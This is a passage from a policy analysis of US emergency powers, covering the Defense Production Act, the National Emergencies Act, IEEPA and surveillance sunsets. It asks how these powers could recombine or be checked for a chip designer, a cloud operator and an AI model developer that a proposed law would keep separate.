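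Lowering gasoline prices is very different from the Defense Production Act's original purpose of supplying the Korean War, but a court would have difficulty calling the petroleum memorandum unlawful, because the Act's present definition of "national defense" expressly includes energy production. In the 1933 bank closure and the 2025 tariffs, by contrast, presidents claimed powers that the text did not clearly give. Most of the DPA's drift from its original purpose came from Congress, through public amendments.

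More amendments are pending. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a Senate bill that would add housing to the definition. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergencies. A pair of House and Senate bills would, in certain cases, stop presidents from denying Title III money to a company because it works with fossil fuels.

Spending has grown as the definition has broadened. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least $4.4 billion for Title III over the six fiscal years to 2025, almost eight times as much per year as in the decade before. That total excludes a separate $10 billion that Congress provided for using the DPA during the pandemic.

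A purpose clause in a separation law would therefore be weak if it only required emergency orders to serve "national defense", because every expansion of the DPA's definition of that term would also widen the exception. Congress could instead list what no emergency order may do to the three firms. A later Congress could still change the list, but only by amending the separation law itself, so a bill about housing or public health would not change it by accident.

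### Higgs and the ratchet

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, offered the best-known explanation of this kind of growth in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a crisis, people demand that the government do something, and it expands. When the crisis passes, the government gives up some of its new powers but keeps others, so it ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. The next expansion starts from there. Higgs called this a ratchet and attributed it partly to the statutes and agencies that a crisis leaves behind, and partly to people getting used to controls they once found extraordinary.

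He also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. Under a rated order for computing time, for example, the government pays for the machines it uses, but no budget records the cost to a startup that loses its place in the queue.

The closest historical parallel to recombination is the federal takeover of the railroads. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson took control of the country's separately owned lines, and the government ran them as one system. Congress required their return within 21 months of the peace, and the owners got them back sooner, in March 1920. But the law that returned the railroads also gave the government more control over their rates and finance, and required regulators to plan their merger into fewer systems. The emergency power ended on time, but by then Congress had come to favor combination. A separation law could fail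 in the same way if legislators concluded from a successful wartime project that chips, cloud and models work better together.

Part of the Trading with the Enemy Act's history also fits Higgs's account fairly well. After 1977 presidents had less power than Roosevelt had gained in 1933, but they had more than Wilson had in 1917, because they could control foreign transactions in peacetime by declaring an emergency. But outside a declared war, they had lost nearly all the power Roosevelt had gained over purely domestic business.

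The DPA is harder to classify because its purposes have only grown, while the set of powers it gives the president shrank sharply in 1953 and has stayed small. Crises drove only some expansions of the definition. The 2003 change came after the September 11 attacks, but Taxpayers for Common Sense links the broader rethinking to the end of the Cold War, when the most obvious military threat had receded.

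Partial retreats are weak evidence for the ratchet, because nobody can observe how large the government would have been without the crisis. Complete reversals are more informative, such as the four DPA titles that Congress let expire in 1953. The Korean War was ending, President Eisenhower had begun removing wage and price controls in February, and the controls annoyed businesses, unions and shoppers every day. Congress gave presidents price controls again in 1970 through a separate law, but let it expire in 1974 after the public had tired of it. Congress has never restored the DPA's power to requisition property.

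Many people subject to these powers were unhappy with them, and the president no longer wanted them. Priority orders survived, perhaps because they burden relatively few people at a time. If that explanation is right, an order that kept the public from using a popular AI model would probably not last long, but an order reserving most of the operator's machines for federal work could last for years. It would displace few startups, and some of those would have closed before the next renewal.

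### Renewals, lapses and the December deadline

By August 2026 Congress had renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times, about once every 17 months, and the September extension added one more. The Congressional Research Service finds at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first covered the whole Gulf War. The second began with a government shutdown, during a debate over the Act's scope, and ended when the shutdown did.

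Recent extensions have become much shorter.

| Law that extended the DPA | New expiry date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Defense bill for fiscal 2019 | September 30, 2025 | Six years |
| Stopgap funding act, November 2025, after the lapse | January 30, 2026 | Four months from the old date |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2026, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 | Eight months |
| Stopgap funding act, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | Ten weeks |

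None of these laws was mainly about the DPA. The latest extension is one sentence that replaces one date with another, placed between provisions on food aid and chemical safety fees (Congressional Record, 2026). A member who wanted to vote against it also had to vote against funding the government, so frequent deadlines gave Congress few real chances to reconsider the powers. Congress used to renew the DPA most often through stand-alone bills, which at least allowed a separate vote on it.

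A week before the December 11 deadline, Congress had not settled what would happen afterward. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on December 3 that negotiators needed to publish a funding bill that weekend (Henderson, 2026, *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*). Democrats wanted the bill to block money for offensive operations against Iran. The White House suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Another short DPA extension could easily go into the same bill. If the talks fail, the Act could lapse again because of an unrelated dispute over the Iran war.

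The legal protection that helps companies defend themselves by sharing information about cyber threats also ends on December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign by banks, utilities and other industries to extend it through 2035. If thieves copied the developer's weights during a lapse, the cloud operator might be more reluctant to tell others what it had seen. An expiry date is a crude safeguard if it ends useful protections along with dangerous powers, and Congress can avoid this by giving them different dates.

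### What survives a lapse

Even a real lapse leaves some obligations under the DPA in force. Section 717 sets the act's expiry date, but it also protects the "carrying out" of contracts and other obligations that began before then. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 lapse, explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones. But they could arguably place new rated orders under umbrella contracts they had already rated, which set general terms and let an agency order what it needs later.

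For the three firms, the timing of a contract could matter more than the expiry date. If the Pentagon signed a rated five-year umbrella contract with the cloud operator on December 10 and the Act lapsed the next night, the government might, on Haynes Boone's reading, keep ordering priority computing time until 2031. An allocation order, which rations the operator's machines among its customers, would be harder to defend, because section 717 protects obligations "entered into" and a company does not enter into an order imposed on it. No court appears to have settled the point.

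Four sections of the Act never expire. One limits presidential power by forbidding wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. Another covers the review of foreign investment. Only the other two, sections 707 and 708, bear on recombination.

| Part of the DPA | After the expiry date | Effect on the three firms |
|---|---|---|
| New rated contracts | Stop | The government cannot use the Act to force a new customer relationship |
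| Existing rated contracts | Continue | Government work keeps its place in the queue |
| New orders under rated umbrella contracts | Arguably continue | Federal use of chips or computing time could still grow |
| Section 707, immunity | Continues | A firm that displaces a customer to fill a rated order keeps its protection from damages |
| Section 708, voluntary agreements | Continues | Firms can still cooperate with an antitrust defense |

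Section 707 gives firms less reason to resist orders under the Act. A startup that lost its computing time would normally sue the cloud operator for breach of contract, but Section 707 protects the operator from liability for damages caused by complying with such an order. This protection continues after the Act lapses, so the operator has little reason to stop filling old rated orders then.

Section 708 matters more for pooling. During a lapse, the government could not order an unwilling developer to accept a new contract, but it could still sponsor an agreement under which the designer, the operator and the developer planned a project together and shared what they needed for it. To do so, the president would have to find a threat to national defense or preparedness. In the June 2026 memorandum on munitions, the president made that finding in one sentence, stating that conditions exist which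 "may pose a direct threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

The Act's definition of national defense is not in any of the four permanent sections. If the main part of the Act lapsed, section 708 would still refer to national defense, but the definition that limits the phrase would apparently expire. A court might keep using the old definition or give the words their ordinary meaning, which could be narrower or broader. Congress probably did not intend this gap.

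A lapse would therefore leave willing firms free to pool their assets and make it harder to compel unwilling ones. That is a problem for a separation law, which is also meant to keep the firms apart, though someone worried mainly about a president seizing control might accept it. The firms may be very willing to cooperate, since joint work with a government customer can bring in money and weaken rivals. The illustrative expiry clause would not end their voluntary agreements, because it covers only orders and the contracts made under them. Congress would need to name section 708 in the clause and give every agreement among the three firms its own end date.

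Presidents can also turn to other statutes when one expires. In January 1991, with the DPA lapsed and the Gulf War days away, President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that based the priority system on several older laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act. Section 18 has no expiry date. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and it allows the government to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses, which is a stronger power than any left in Title I. But section 18 has a narrower reach. It covers articles and materials, so it would apply much more clearly to military chips than to cloud computing or a model.

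Export controls are an even clearer case. In August 2001, with the Export Administration Act about to expire, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, partly because of the expiry, and used IEEPA to keep the rules in force. Presidents renewed that emergency until Congress passed a replacement law in 2018. The Act had expired as its sunset clause required, yet exporters followed much the same rules for 17 more years. This is probably the best evidence that a law with an expiry date also needs a rule forbidding the government to do the same thing under another law. Such a substitution counts as a failure under the illustrative statute, but the expiry clause doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

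### Expiry dates in surveillance law

People often cite the Patriot Act as an example of failed sunsets, because Congress made all but two of its expiring provisions permanent. One of the remaining two let investigators demand business records, and the other let them follow a suspect from phone to phone without a new order each time. Congress kept renewing both until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the business records provision to collect most Americans' phone records in bulk.

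The provisions next expired two years later, on June 1, 2015. The following day Congress restored them in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection. Without the deadline, supporters of the program could have ignored the reformers. But the deadline alone had not been enough to bring about reform, since Congress had renewed the same provision several times before Snowden revealed the program to the public.

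In March 2020 the provisions lapsed again. The House and Senate had passed different bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never finished the renewal. The FBI went back to an older, narrower power to obtain records. Investigations that had begun before the lapse could continue under the old rules, much as existing contracts do under the DPA. Still, a president's security powers shrank because Congress did nothing. That is hard to explain on Posner and Vermeule's account, though the president's own hostility contributed to the lapse.

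Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has followed the more familiar pattern of repeated renewal. Congress passed it in 2008 to let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, an amendment to require a warrant before officials searched the collected messages for information about Americans failed in the House on a tie of 212 to 212.

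The same renewal widened the definition of the companies that must help, so that it included many service providers with access to equipment used to store or transmit communications. The wider definition may well cover a cloud operator's data centers. According to press reports, the change was a response to court rulings in favor of a data center company. The executive can use a renewal vote to ask for more power, and a bill that must pass is a good place to put the request. Supporters of expiry dates usually assume that the vote gives Congress a chance to tighten the power.

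Critics did limit the 2024 law's extension of section 702 to two years, ending in April 2026, instead of the five they had feared. But surveillance can continue after the law expires. Each year a special court approves certifications that set out the categories of foreign intelligence the government may collect, and a certification approved before a lapse remains valid until its own expiry date. In 2024 the government obtained new certifications shortly before the deadline, which would have let the program continue into 2025 even if Congress had refused to renew it.

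Congress could write a stricter rule for the AI industry that ends all activity under the emergency powers on the expiry date, with a short period to wind it down. That would be more disruptive than the surveillance rule, because a data center would have to move large jobs and a chip order might be half finished. Even the strict rule would come too late for model weights that had already been copied, unless it also required the government to delete them and let someone check that it had done so.

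### What H.R. 7688 would change

The Congressional Research Service reads H.R. 7688 as limiting all Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If that is right, the president could no longer issue rated orders in ordinary times under the bill.

The bill's text suggests something narrower. Its sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the three triggers appear in subsection (b) of section 101, which covers only the use of the powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president already has to make scarcity findings for that use, and the bill would add the triggers to those findings. The subsection on priority orders and compelled acceptance would not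 mention the triggers.

On this reading, the government could keep issuing ordinary rated orders without an emergency. According to a government audit cited by Haynes Boone, agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or roughly a thousand a day. Congress is unlikely to have meant to stop nearly all of these between emergencies, so the narrower reading also makes better practical sense. But that reading leaves the simplest route to recombination, separate orders to each firm under one federal plan, almost as open as it is now.

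The president can currently issue those ordinary orders when he or she deems them "necessary or appropriate" to promote national defense. The bill's main new restriction on them is to delete "or appropriate", so the president would have to deem an order necessary. That could matter to a conscientious government lawyer, but a judge would still have little to review because "deems" leaves the question to the president's opinion.

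The triggers are also weak where they apply, because the president can satisfy one of them by declaring an emergency or citing one already in force. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have kept it going. A president who wanted to ration AI chips to build a defensive model could plausibly say that the rationing addressed that emergency. The word "address" still requires a connection between the order and the emergency, which some existing powers do not.

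The bill's most useful change for a separated industry is its one-year limit on market controls, which could be extended by 180 days. But a developer that could not buy chips for 18 months might not survive. The text also does not specify whether the president could end the controls and start a new period a week later. And because the limit covers a "material", the government could argue that it does not apply to computing time.

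Other parts of the bill would loosen the rules. Federal agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of "critical technologies" under Title I. Such regulations set the grounds on which a company may refuse a rated order. If AI models counted as a critical technology, an agency might remove a developer's right to refuse an order for them. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order tenfold, to $100,000.

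The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and semiconductors, affect national defense. The study itself would not give the president power over these technologies, but the DPA's history suggests that money and orders may follow once officials start to treat an industry as part of national defense.

The bill's five-year extension, to September 30, 2031, is similar in length to the 2014 and 2018 renewals, which added five and six years. The Congressional Research Service observes that long extensions save legislative work, while short ones give members time to consider changes. In 2025 and 2026, however, short extensions mostly led to further short extensions. A five-year extension would be reasonable if it came with substantial limits, and it would address the complaint that companies cannot plan around a power that may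 lapse, but the limits in H.R. 7688 are modest. Congress would also face no deadline to reconsider the powers until late in the next presidential term.

H.R. 7688 has not become law. In June, the bill tracker wtfvote.us listed it on the calendar of measures waiting for a House vote (*DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). In mid-August it had no Senate companion. The House passed its annual defense bill in July, but Congress had still not finished work on that bill by November 30, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). September's stopgap changed only the DPA's expiry date. If Congress does not enact the new limits before its term ends in early January, H.R. 7688 will expire and the next Congress will have to start again.

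## Whether Congress says no, and whether it is told

Since passing the National Emergencies Act (NEA) in 1976, Congress has ended one national emergency by its own vote. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency up to early 2025. The only one to become law ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself. A clause requiring Congress to approve any recombination of the chip designer, the cloud operator and the model developer would work only if Congress were willing to refuse a president and members knew what they were voting on.

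### What the 1976 Act expected of Congress

In the early 1970s a special Senate committee set out to study President Truman's Korean War emergency, the only one it knew to be in force. It found three others still in force, declared over a banking crisis, a postal strike, and currency and trade.

To keep emergencies from lasting unnoticed, the NEA let Congress end them by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, and called for Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on doing so. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

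The Act also sets a timetable for a resolution to end an emergency. A committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the full chamber must vote within three days after that. The other chamber then has the same 18 days, so Congress could finish in 36 days. But either chamber can vote to set a different timetable, and the Act provides no way to enforce the deadlines. None of the 16 resolutions went through the full statutory procedure.

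Congress also largely ignored the requirement to meet every six months. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under Frank Church, who had led the special committee, reviewed President Carter's Iran emergency twice in 1980 and each time told him that no resolution was warranted. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such review until a House member introduced a resolution in the 2005–2006 Congress. By then Congress had come to treat the requirement as permission to vote if it chose to.

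### *Chadha* and the arithmetic of a veto

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but in 1975 the House voted to reverse that decision, under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House had in effect made law, which the Constitution allows only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions under the NEA, which needed the support of both chambers but did not go to the president. In dissent, Justice Byron White warned that the ruling doomed similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

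In 1985, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the NEA with a joint resolution but left the old wording in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A section of the 2026 ARTICLE ONE Act would correct that wording.

The table compares the votes needed under each rule. It assumes that every member votes and that the vice president breaks a Senate tie in the president's favor.

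| Rule | What ends an emergency the president wants to keep | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, 1976 | Majorities in both chambers | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| Joint resolution, since 1985 | Two-thirds of both chambers, after a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
| Approval rule | Either chamber rejects the emergency or does not vote on it | 218 representatives or 51 senators; none if no vote takes place |

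An approval rule would therefore lower the number of votes opponents need and require them to win in only one chamber, whereas today they must win in both. Ordinarily 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate. Under an approval rule, this would let a minority end an emergency, but the main reform bills limit debate so that a simple majority decides.

### The record of declarations and votes

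By late June 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows at least 47 of them still in force. The status of several others is unclear, including the 2009 swine flu emergency, which no president seems to have ended or renewed. The number in force was 34 in October 2019, and Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, a summary of the bill's 2023–2024 version, put it at 41. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of President Trump's second term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, and Trump declared that many in his first month back.

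The Act's yearly deadline has not always worked either, because an automatic expiry date works only if someone notices it and insists on it. The Brennan Center notes that a 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. The emergency continued anyway and is still in force.

Congress has come closest to refusing a president in disputes over the border wall and tariffs. In February 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 to end the border wall emergency, and the Senate agreed in March with 12 Republican votes. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and 248 representatives voted to override him, 38 fewer than needed. Congress passed a second resolution in September, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House, and Trump vetoed that too. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the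 first day of his second term.

In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, but a resolution against the worldwide tariffs failed in a 49 to 49 tie. In October the Senate passed three resolutions in three days to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Brazil (52 to 48), Canada (50 to 46) and most of the world (51 to 47).

House leaders stopped these resolutions by changing how the House counted days. The NEA gives a committee 15 calendar days to act on a resolution, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions on the February tariff emergencies. It later did much the same for the worldwide tariffs. *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties* (2025), a page on the unofficial bill tracker congress.wiki, records no progress on the October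 resolution about Canada after that month.

The House's block ran out at the end of January 2026. On February 10 members voted 217 to 214 against renewing it. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans in favor. Nine days later the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and Trump ended the tariffs he had imposed under the law. Congress had not ended any of the tariff emergencies by then.

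### What the reform bills would change

Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in August 2026. An earlier version passed a House committee in September 2024, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026). Cohen also sponsored H.R. 3908, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the strictest of the three bills, the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act*, in May 2024.

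| Feature | ARTICLE ONE Act (2026) | H.R. 3908 (2025) | REPUBLIC Act, as introduced (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period without approval | 30 calendar days | 20 session days in the Senate, 20 legislative days in the House | 30 days |
| Length of each renewal | One year | One year | 90 days |
| Overall limit | None | Five years | Five years |
| Time before a committee loses control of the resolution | 10 calendar days | 10 calendar days in the Senate, seven legislative days in the House | 10 calendar days |
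| If Congress does not approve | No new declaration over "the same circumstances" during that president's term | The same, but over "substantially the same circumstances" | As in the ARTICLE ONE Act |
| Emergencies that use only IEEPA | Exempt | Exempt, even if the president also uses certain sanctions and immigration laws | Not exempt |

A Senate committee softened Paul's bill before reporting it in December 2024. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024) has yearly renewals, no five-year limit and an exemption for emergencies that use only IEEPA. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Paul offered the REPUBLIC Act again in January 2025 as an amendment to an immigration bill.

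The way each bill counts days could matter a great deal. Neither chamber sits every day, so the 20 days in H.R. 3908 could easily take more than a month, and longer over a recess. Each chamber also has some control over when its legislative day ends. After the House's treatment of calendar days in 2025, it would be unwise to let a chamber's schedule determine how long an emergency lasts. The ARTICLE ONE Act is safer because its 30-day limit is in a separate section that neither chamber could change on its own, although either may change the Act's voting procedures, which are internal rules.

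Thirty days is enough time to force a vote, and a willing majority could finish in about three weeks. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, any member can introduce a resolution of approval. If a House committee does nothing for 10 days, members can move to take the resolution up from the third legislative day after that, with two hours of debate. The resolution would then skip committee in the Senate, which could spend up to four hours debating whether to take it up and up to 10 hours debating the resolution itself.

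The ARTICLE ONE Act would also let Congress approve an emergency but refuse some of the powers. The president must list the statutes he or she wants to use, and members may offer amendments to strike any of them. H.R. 3908 lets Congress approve part of the list too, but it bans amendments in the Senate. After an attack on the power grid, for example, members who could strike a power they opposed could still support the rest of the response.

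All three bills would end contracts that the president made under emergency powers, though the ARTICLE ONE Act preserves rights and duties that have already matured. A cloud operator that had supplied computing time for 30 days could probably still collect payment, but its machines would no longer be reserved.

A president could try to get around the bar on new declarations by describing the circumstances differently, citing the stolen model in the first declaration and the damaged grid in the second. The phrase "substantially the same" makes this harder, but a court would still have to compare the two declarations. The bar also ends with the president's term, even if the same person wins the next election.

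Like the ARTICLE ONE Act, H.R. 3908 tries to stop later laws from overriding it by accident, but it mistakenly dates that protection from the enactment of "the Congressional Power of the Purse Act", an older bill that Congress never passed. The IEEPA exemption repeats the error. A judge might apply both provisions despite the error, but anyone who borrows the wording for a separation law should check which act it names.

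### Whether the president's own party would refuse

A chamber controlled by the president's own party can still vote against his emergencies. The Republican Senate voted against Trump's in 2019 and 2025, and the Republican House did so in February 2026. When the majority is small, very few of its members have to dissent. In April 2025, when there were 53 Republican senators, four of them joined all the Democrats to provide the 51 votes against the Canada emergency.

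If senators had voted the same way under an approval rule, the border wall and Canada emergencies would have ended within about a month. The emergency behind the worldwide tariffs would have continued, because Vice President JD Vance would have broken the 49–49 tie in favor of approval.

These votes probably overstate how often Congress would refuse. A senator who expects a veto, or expects the House to block the resolution, can object without changing anything. If the same vote would end the president's policy, party leaders would press senators much harder. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected Congress to approve most declarations under the 2019 version of the ARTICLE ONE Act. CBO's *H.R. 3988, ARTICLE ONE Act* (2024), an estimate for a later version, adds that the office cannot predict how many declarations there will be or when.

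Whether Congress objects also depends on the subject of the emergency. Tariffs raised prices for voters in every district, and the border wall took money from military construction projects that members had already won for their states. Neither followed an attack. Three days after September 11, Congress authorized military force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. An order to three AI companies after a cyberattack on the grid would resemble the 2001 case much more than the 2025 tariffs, at least for the first month, and few voters would feel its cost directly.

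Congress would therefore probably approve the first extension and be more willing to refuse later ones, once members knew more and the fear had eased. That makes the length of each extension more important than the length of the first period. Under a one-year renewal, startups that had lost their computing time might go out of business before members voted again. The illustrative clause allows six-month extensions, but the 90 days in the original REPUBLIC Act would suit this industry better.

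### The exemption for IEEPA

*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 exempted all but three of the 34 emergencies in force that October. A Senate committee wanted to preserve the president's flexibility to impose economic sanctions, so the reform would leave most emergencies as they are.

The 2025 tariff emergencies relied on IEEPA, so most of them would probably have been exempt as well. These were the emergencies Congress had most recently shown it was willing to end. The 2019 Senate bill at least included a ban on tariffs under IEEPA, which the 2026 bill lacks, though the Supreme Court's ruling has since made one less necessary.

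The exemption matters less for direct orders to the three firms, because IEEPA gives the president little basis for running domestic businesses. But IEEPA can still affect them. President Biden's 2023 AI order used an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hacking to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who were training large models.

To prevent misuse of the exemption, the House text of the ARTICLE ONE Act applies the approval rule to the whole emergency if a president combines IEEPA with any other emergency power. But a president could still declare two emergencies over the same attack, one of them using only IEEPA. If Congress refused to approve the other, the bar on new declarations would not affect the IEEPA emergency, because the bill puts IEEPA-only emergencies under a different title.

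This gap could also affect the Defense Production Act (DPA), because its spending waiver requires only that some declared emergency exist. A president might cite an IEEPA emergency that never needed a vote. Opponents could argue that the waiver is itself an emergency power, so using it would end the exemption. Congress could settle this by stating in the separation law that an emergency exempt from approval cannot support any order, waiver or payment involving the three firms.

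### An approval rule that presidents waive

Section 303 of the DPA already requires an act of Congress for purchases and subsidies above $50 million. In theory this is as strong as the approval rule reformers want, because the spending cannot go ahead if Congress does nothing.

Presidents avoid the rule by using the waiver for declared emergencies or severe shortages. The first condition is easily met, because President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has never ended. The Brennan Center lists five of President Trump's April 2026 determinations under section 303 as expansions of the energy emergency he had declared 15 months earlier. Even if Congress ended every emergency, presidents could still waive the rule for a severe shortage, and they decide for themselves whether one exists.

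H.R. 7688 would replace both the approval requirement and the waiver with written notice to Congress of spending above $100 million. The Congressional Research Service says the bill would also move the decision to use section 303 from the president to a member of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials.

There is a practical case for Congress to trade an approval right that presidents regularly waive for notice that they could not waive. But Congress could get more by deleting only the waiver and keeping the approval requirement. A billion-dollar purchase of computing time from the cloud operator would then need its own vote, whereas under H.R. 7688 it would need only a letter and money Congress had already provided. Moving the decision to a committee member would also make it harder for voters to hold the president responsible.

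An approval rule for the AI industry would need to have no waiver. If some orders cannot wait for a vote, letting them take effect for a fixed first period is better than a waiver, because the period ends without anyone having to decide that the urgency is over.

### Reports that arrive late or not at all

The NEA requires a spending report within 90 days after the end of each six-month period. A president could comply and still deliver the first report nine months into an emergency, well after a 30-day approval vote. The executive branch appears to have stopped sending most of these reports long ago.

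The DPA has a similar history. In 2009 Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee to coordinate the government's use of the Act. It required the president to appoint an executive director and the committee to report each year on every use of the DPA. The Congressional Research Service finds that no president has ever appointed one. Congress responded in 2014 by dropping the requirement for a director, and it also narrowed the annual report to Title I.

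H.R. 7688 would reverse much of this. Agencies would send the committee yearly strategies listing what they had done under Titles I and III. The director of the White House budget office would develop a dashboard of all DPA actions, and officials would have to testify after each annual report. The responsible congressional committees would get the documents for equity deals within 10 days. If an agency repeatedly failed to file complete reports, the director would have to defer its use of DPA money, a real penalty. But the director serves at the president's pleasure and might be slow to call a report incomplete if the president preferred secrecy.

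The reform bills would also speed up reporting. H.R. 3908 would require a report with the declaration, including any contracts the president expects to sign, and updates every three months. The ARTICLE ONE Act would require updates every six months and make the NEA's spending reports public. The act's other reports would go to the Speaker, the House minority leader, the House transportation committee, and the Senate homeland security committee. Neither committee oversees the DPA, so the members who know the DPA best might have to ask colleagues for the reports.

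### Orders written in advance

Presidents also keep draft emergency orders that Congress has never seen. The Eisenhower administration wrote the first of these presidential emergency action documents to prepare for a nuclear attack. H.R. 3908 refers to about 56 of them, a number from the Justice Department's budget request for fiscal 2022. None has become public. Records from George W. Bush's presidential library show that officials prepared at least one that would use section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president take over communications facilities.

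A draft order directing cloud companies or model developers may exist. If it does, Congress might not learn of it until the day the president signs it, when there would be no time to question its legal basis.

H.R. 3908 would give the homeland security, judiciary, intelligence and House oversight committees every existing document within 15 days of the bill becoming law, and every new or revised one within 30 days of its approval. Other committees would receive the documents that concern their subjects. The definition covers documents that carry that official name or that officials designed for an emergency that "disrupts normal governmental or legislative processes". A plan for rated orders to the three firms might not meet either test, because it could have a different name, and Congress and the agencies could be working normally while the government tried to trace a stolen model. A disclosure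 clause for AI would have to cover any draft order to the firms, whatever officials call it.

### The secret meaning of section 215

The bulk collection of phone records shows that Congress can receive reports and still not understand what it is renewing. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a special court that sits in secret for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted the argument that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant because investigators needed to search the whole collection to find a few useful connections. A member of Congress could read the statute carefully and not guess that "relevant" was being interpreted so broadly.

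The published reports revealed little about how much data the government was collecting. Each year the Justice Department reported the number of applications for business records, and for 2012 the total was 212. A request for the calling records of millions of customers counted as one application, the same as a request for one suspect's hotel bill.

The executive branch did tell the intelligence and judiciary committees about the program. Before the renewals of 2010 and 2011, it also wrote a classified summary for other members to read in a secure room. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the summary with the rest of the House, which included many newly elected members. Senators who knew about the program could not describe it in public. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans learned how the government read the law, "they will be stunned and they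 will be angry". The Senate passed the renewal the same day by 72 votes to 23.

The program ran for seven years before Edward Snowden revealed it. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorized it. The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the law after the briefings. The judges disagreed, partly because many members of Congress and the public had not known about that reading.

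The DPA could develop a secret meaning in the same way. Government lawyers might conclude in a classified opinion that the power to allocate "services" includes a power to require a copy of the model. The committees might then hear only that an agency had issued 40 rated orders that quarter. The report would be accurate, but it would omit the new legal interpretation, which the committees would most need to know about.

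### What an AI disclosure clause would have to reveal

The illustrative clause gives the committees 48 hours' notice of each order and the public a version within 30 days. The public deadline is too late. An order ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it, so the public might see it only after the vote. Ten days would be better, since that is when a committee would lose control of a resolution under the ARTICLE ONE Act. A stronger clause could look like this.

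| What the government reveals | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of each order or voluntary agreement, the statute behind it and its end date | Party leaders in both chambers, and the committees for the DPA, the armed forces, commerce, the judiciary and intelligence | 48 hours |
| The legal reasoning, including any opinion that applies a statute to a new kind of demand | The same people, and every other member before a vote | 48 hours, and before officials rely on a changed reading |
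| The share of each firm's chips, computing time or model access that federal orders take up, and the projects they serve | All members, with totals for the public | 10 days, then monthly |
| The location of any copy of weights or data outside the firm that owns it, and who can use it | The committees and the owner | 48 hours, and again on deletion |
| Draft orders that officials have prepared for the three firms | The committees | 30 days after approval |
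| A public version naming the firms, the statute, the purpose and the scale | The public | 10 days |

The second row responds directly to section 215, because it would reveal how the government interprets the law as well as how often it uses it. The third row is meant to expose recombination. A single order for a tenth of the operator's machines might look harmless, but a monthly total could show that the same federal project also had most of the designer's new chips and daily access to the developer's engineers. A short running total would also be easier to read than hundreds of separate notices. The fourth row would matter even if the ban on forced sharing worked, because a developer might hand over copies voluntarily.

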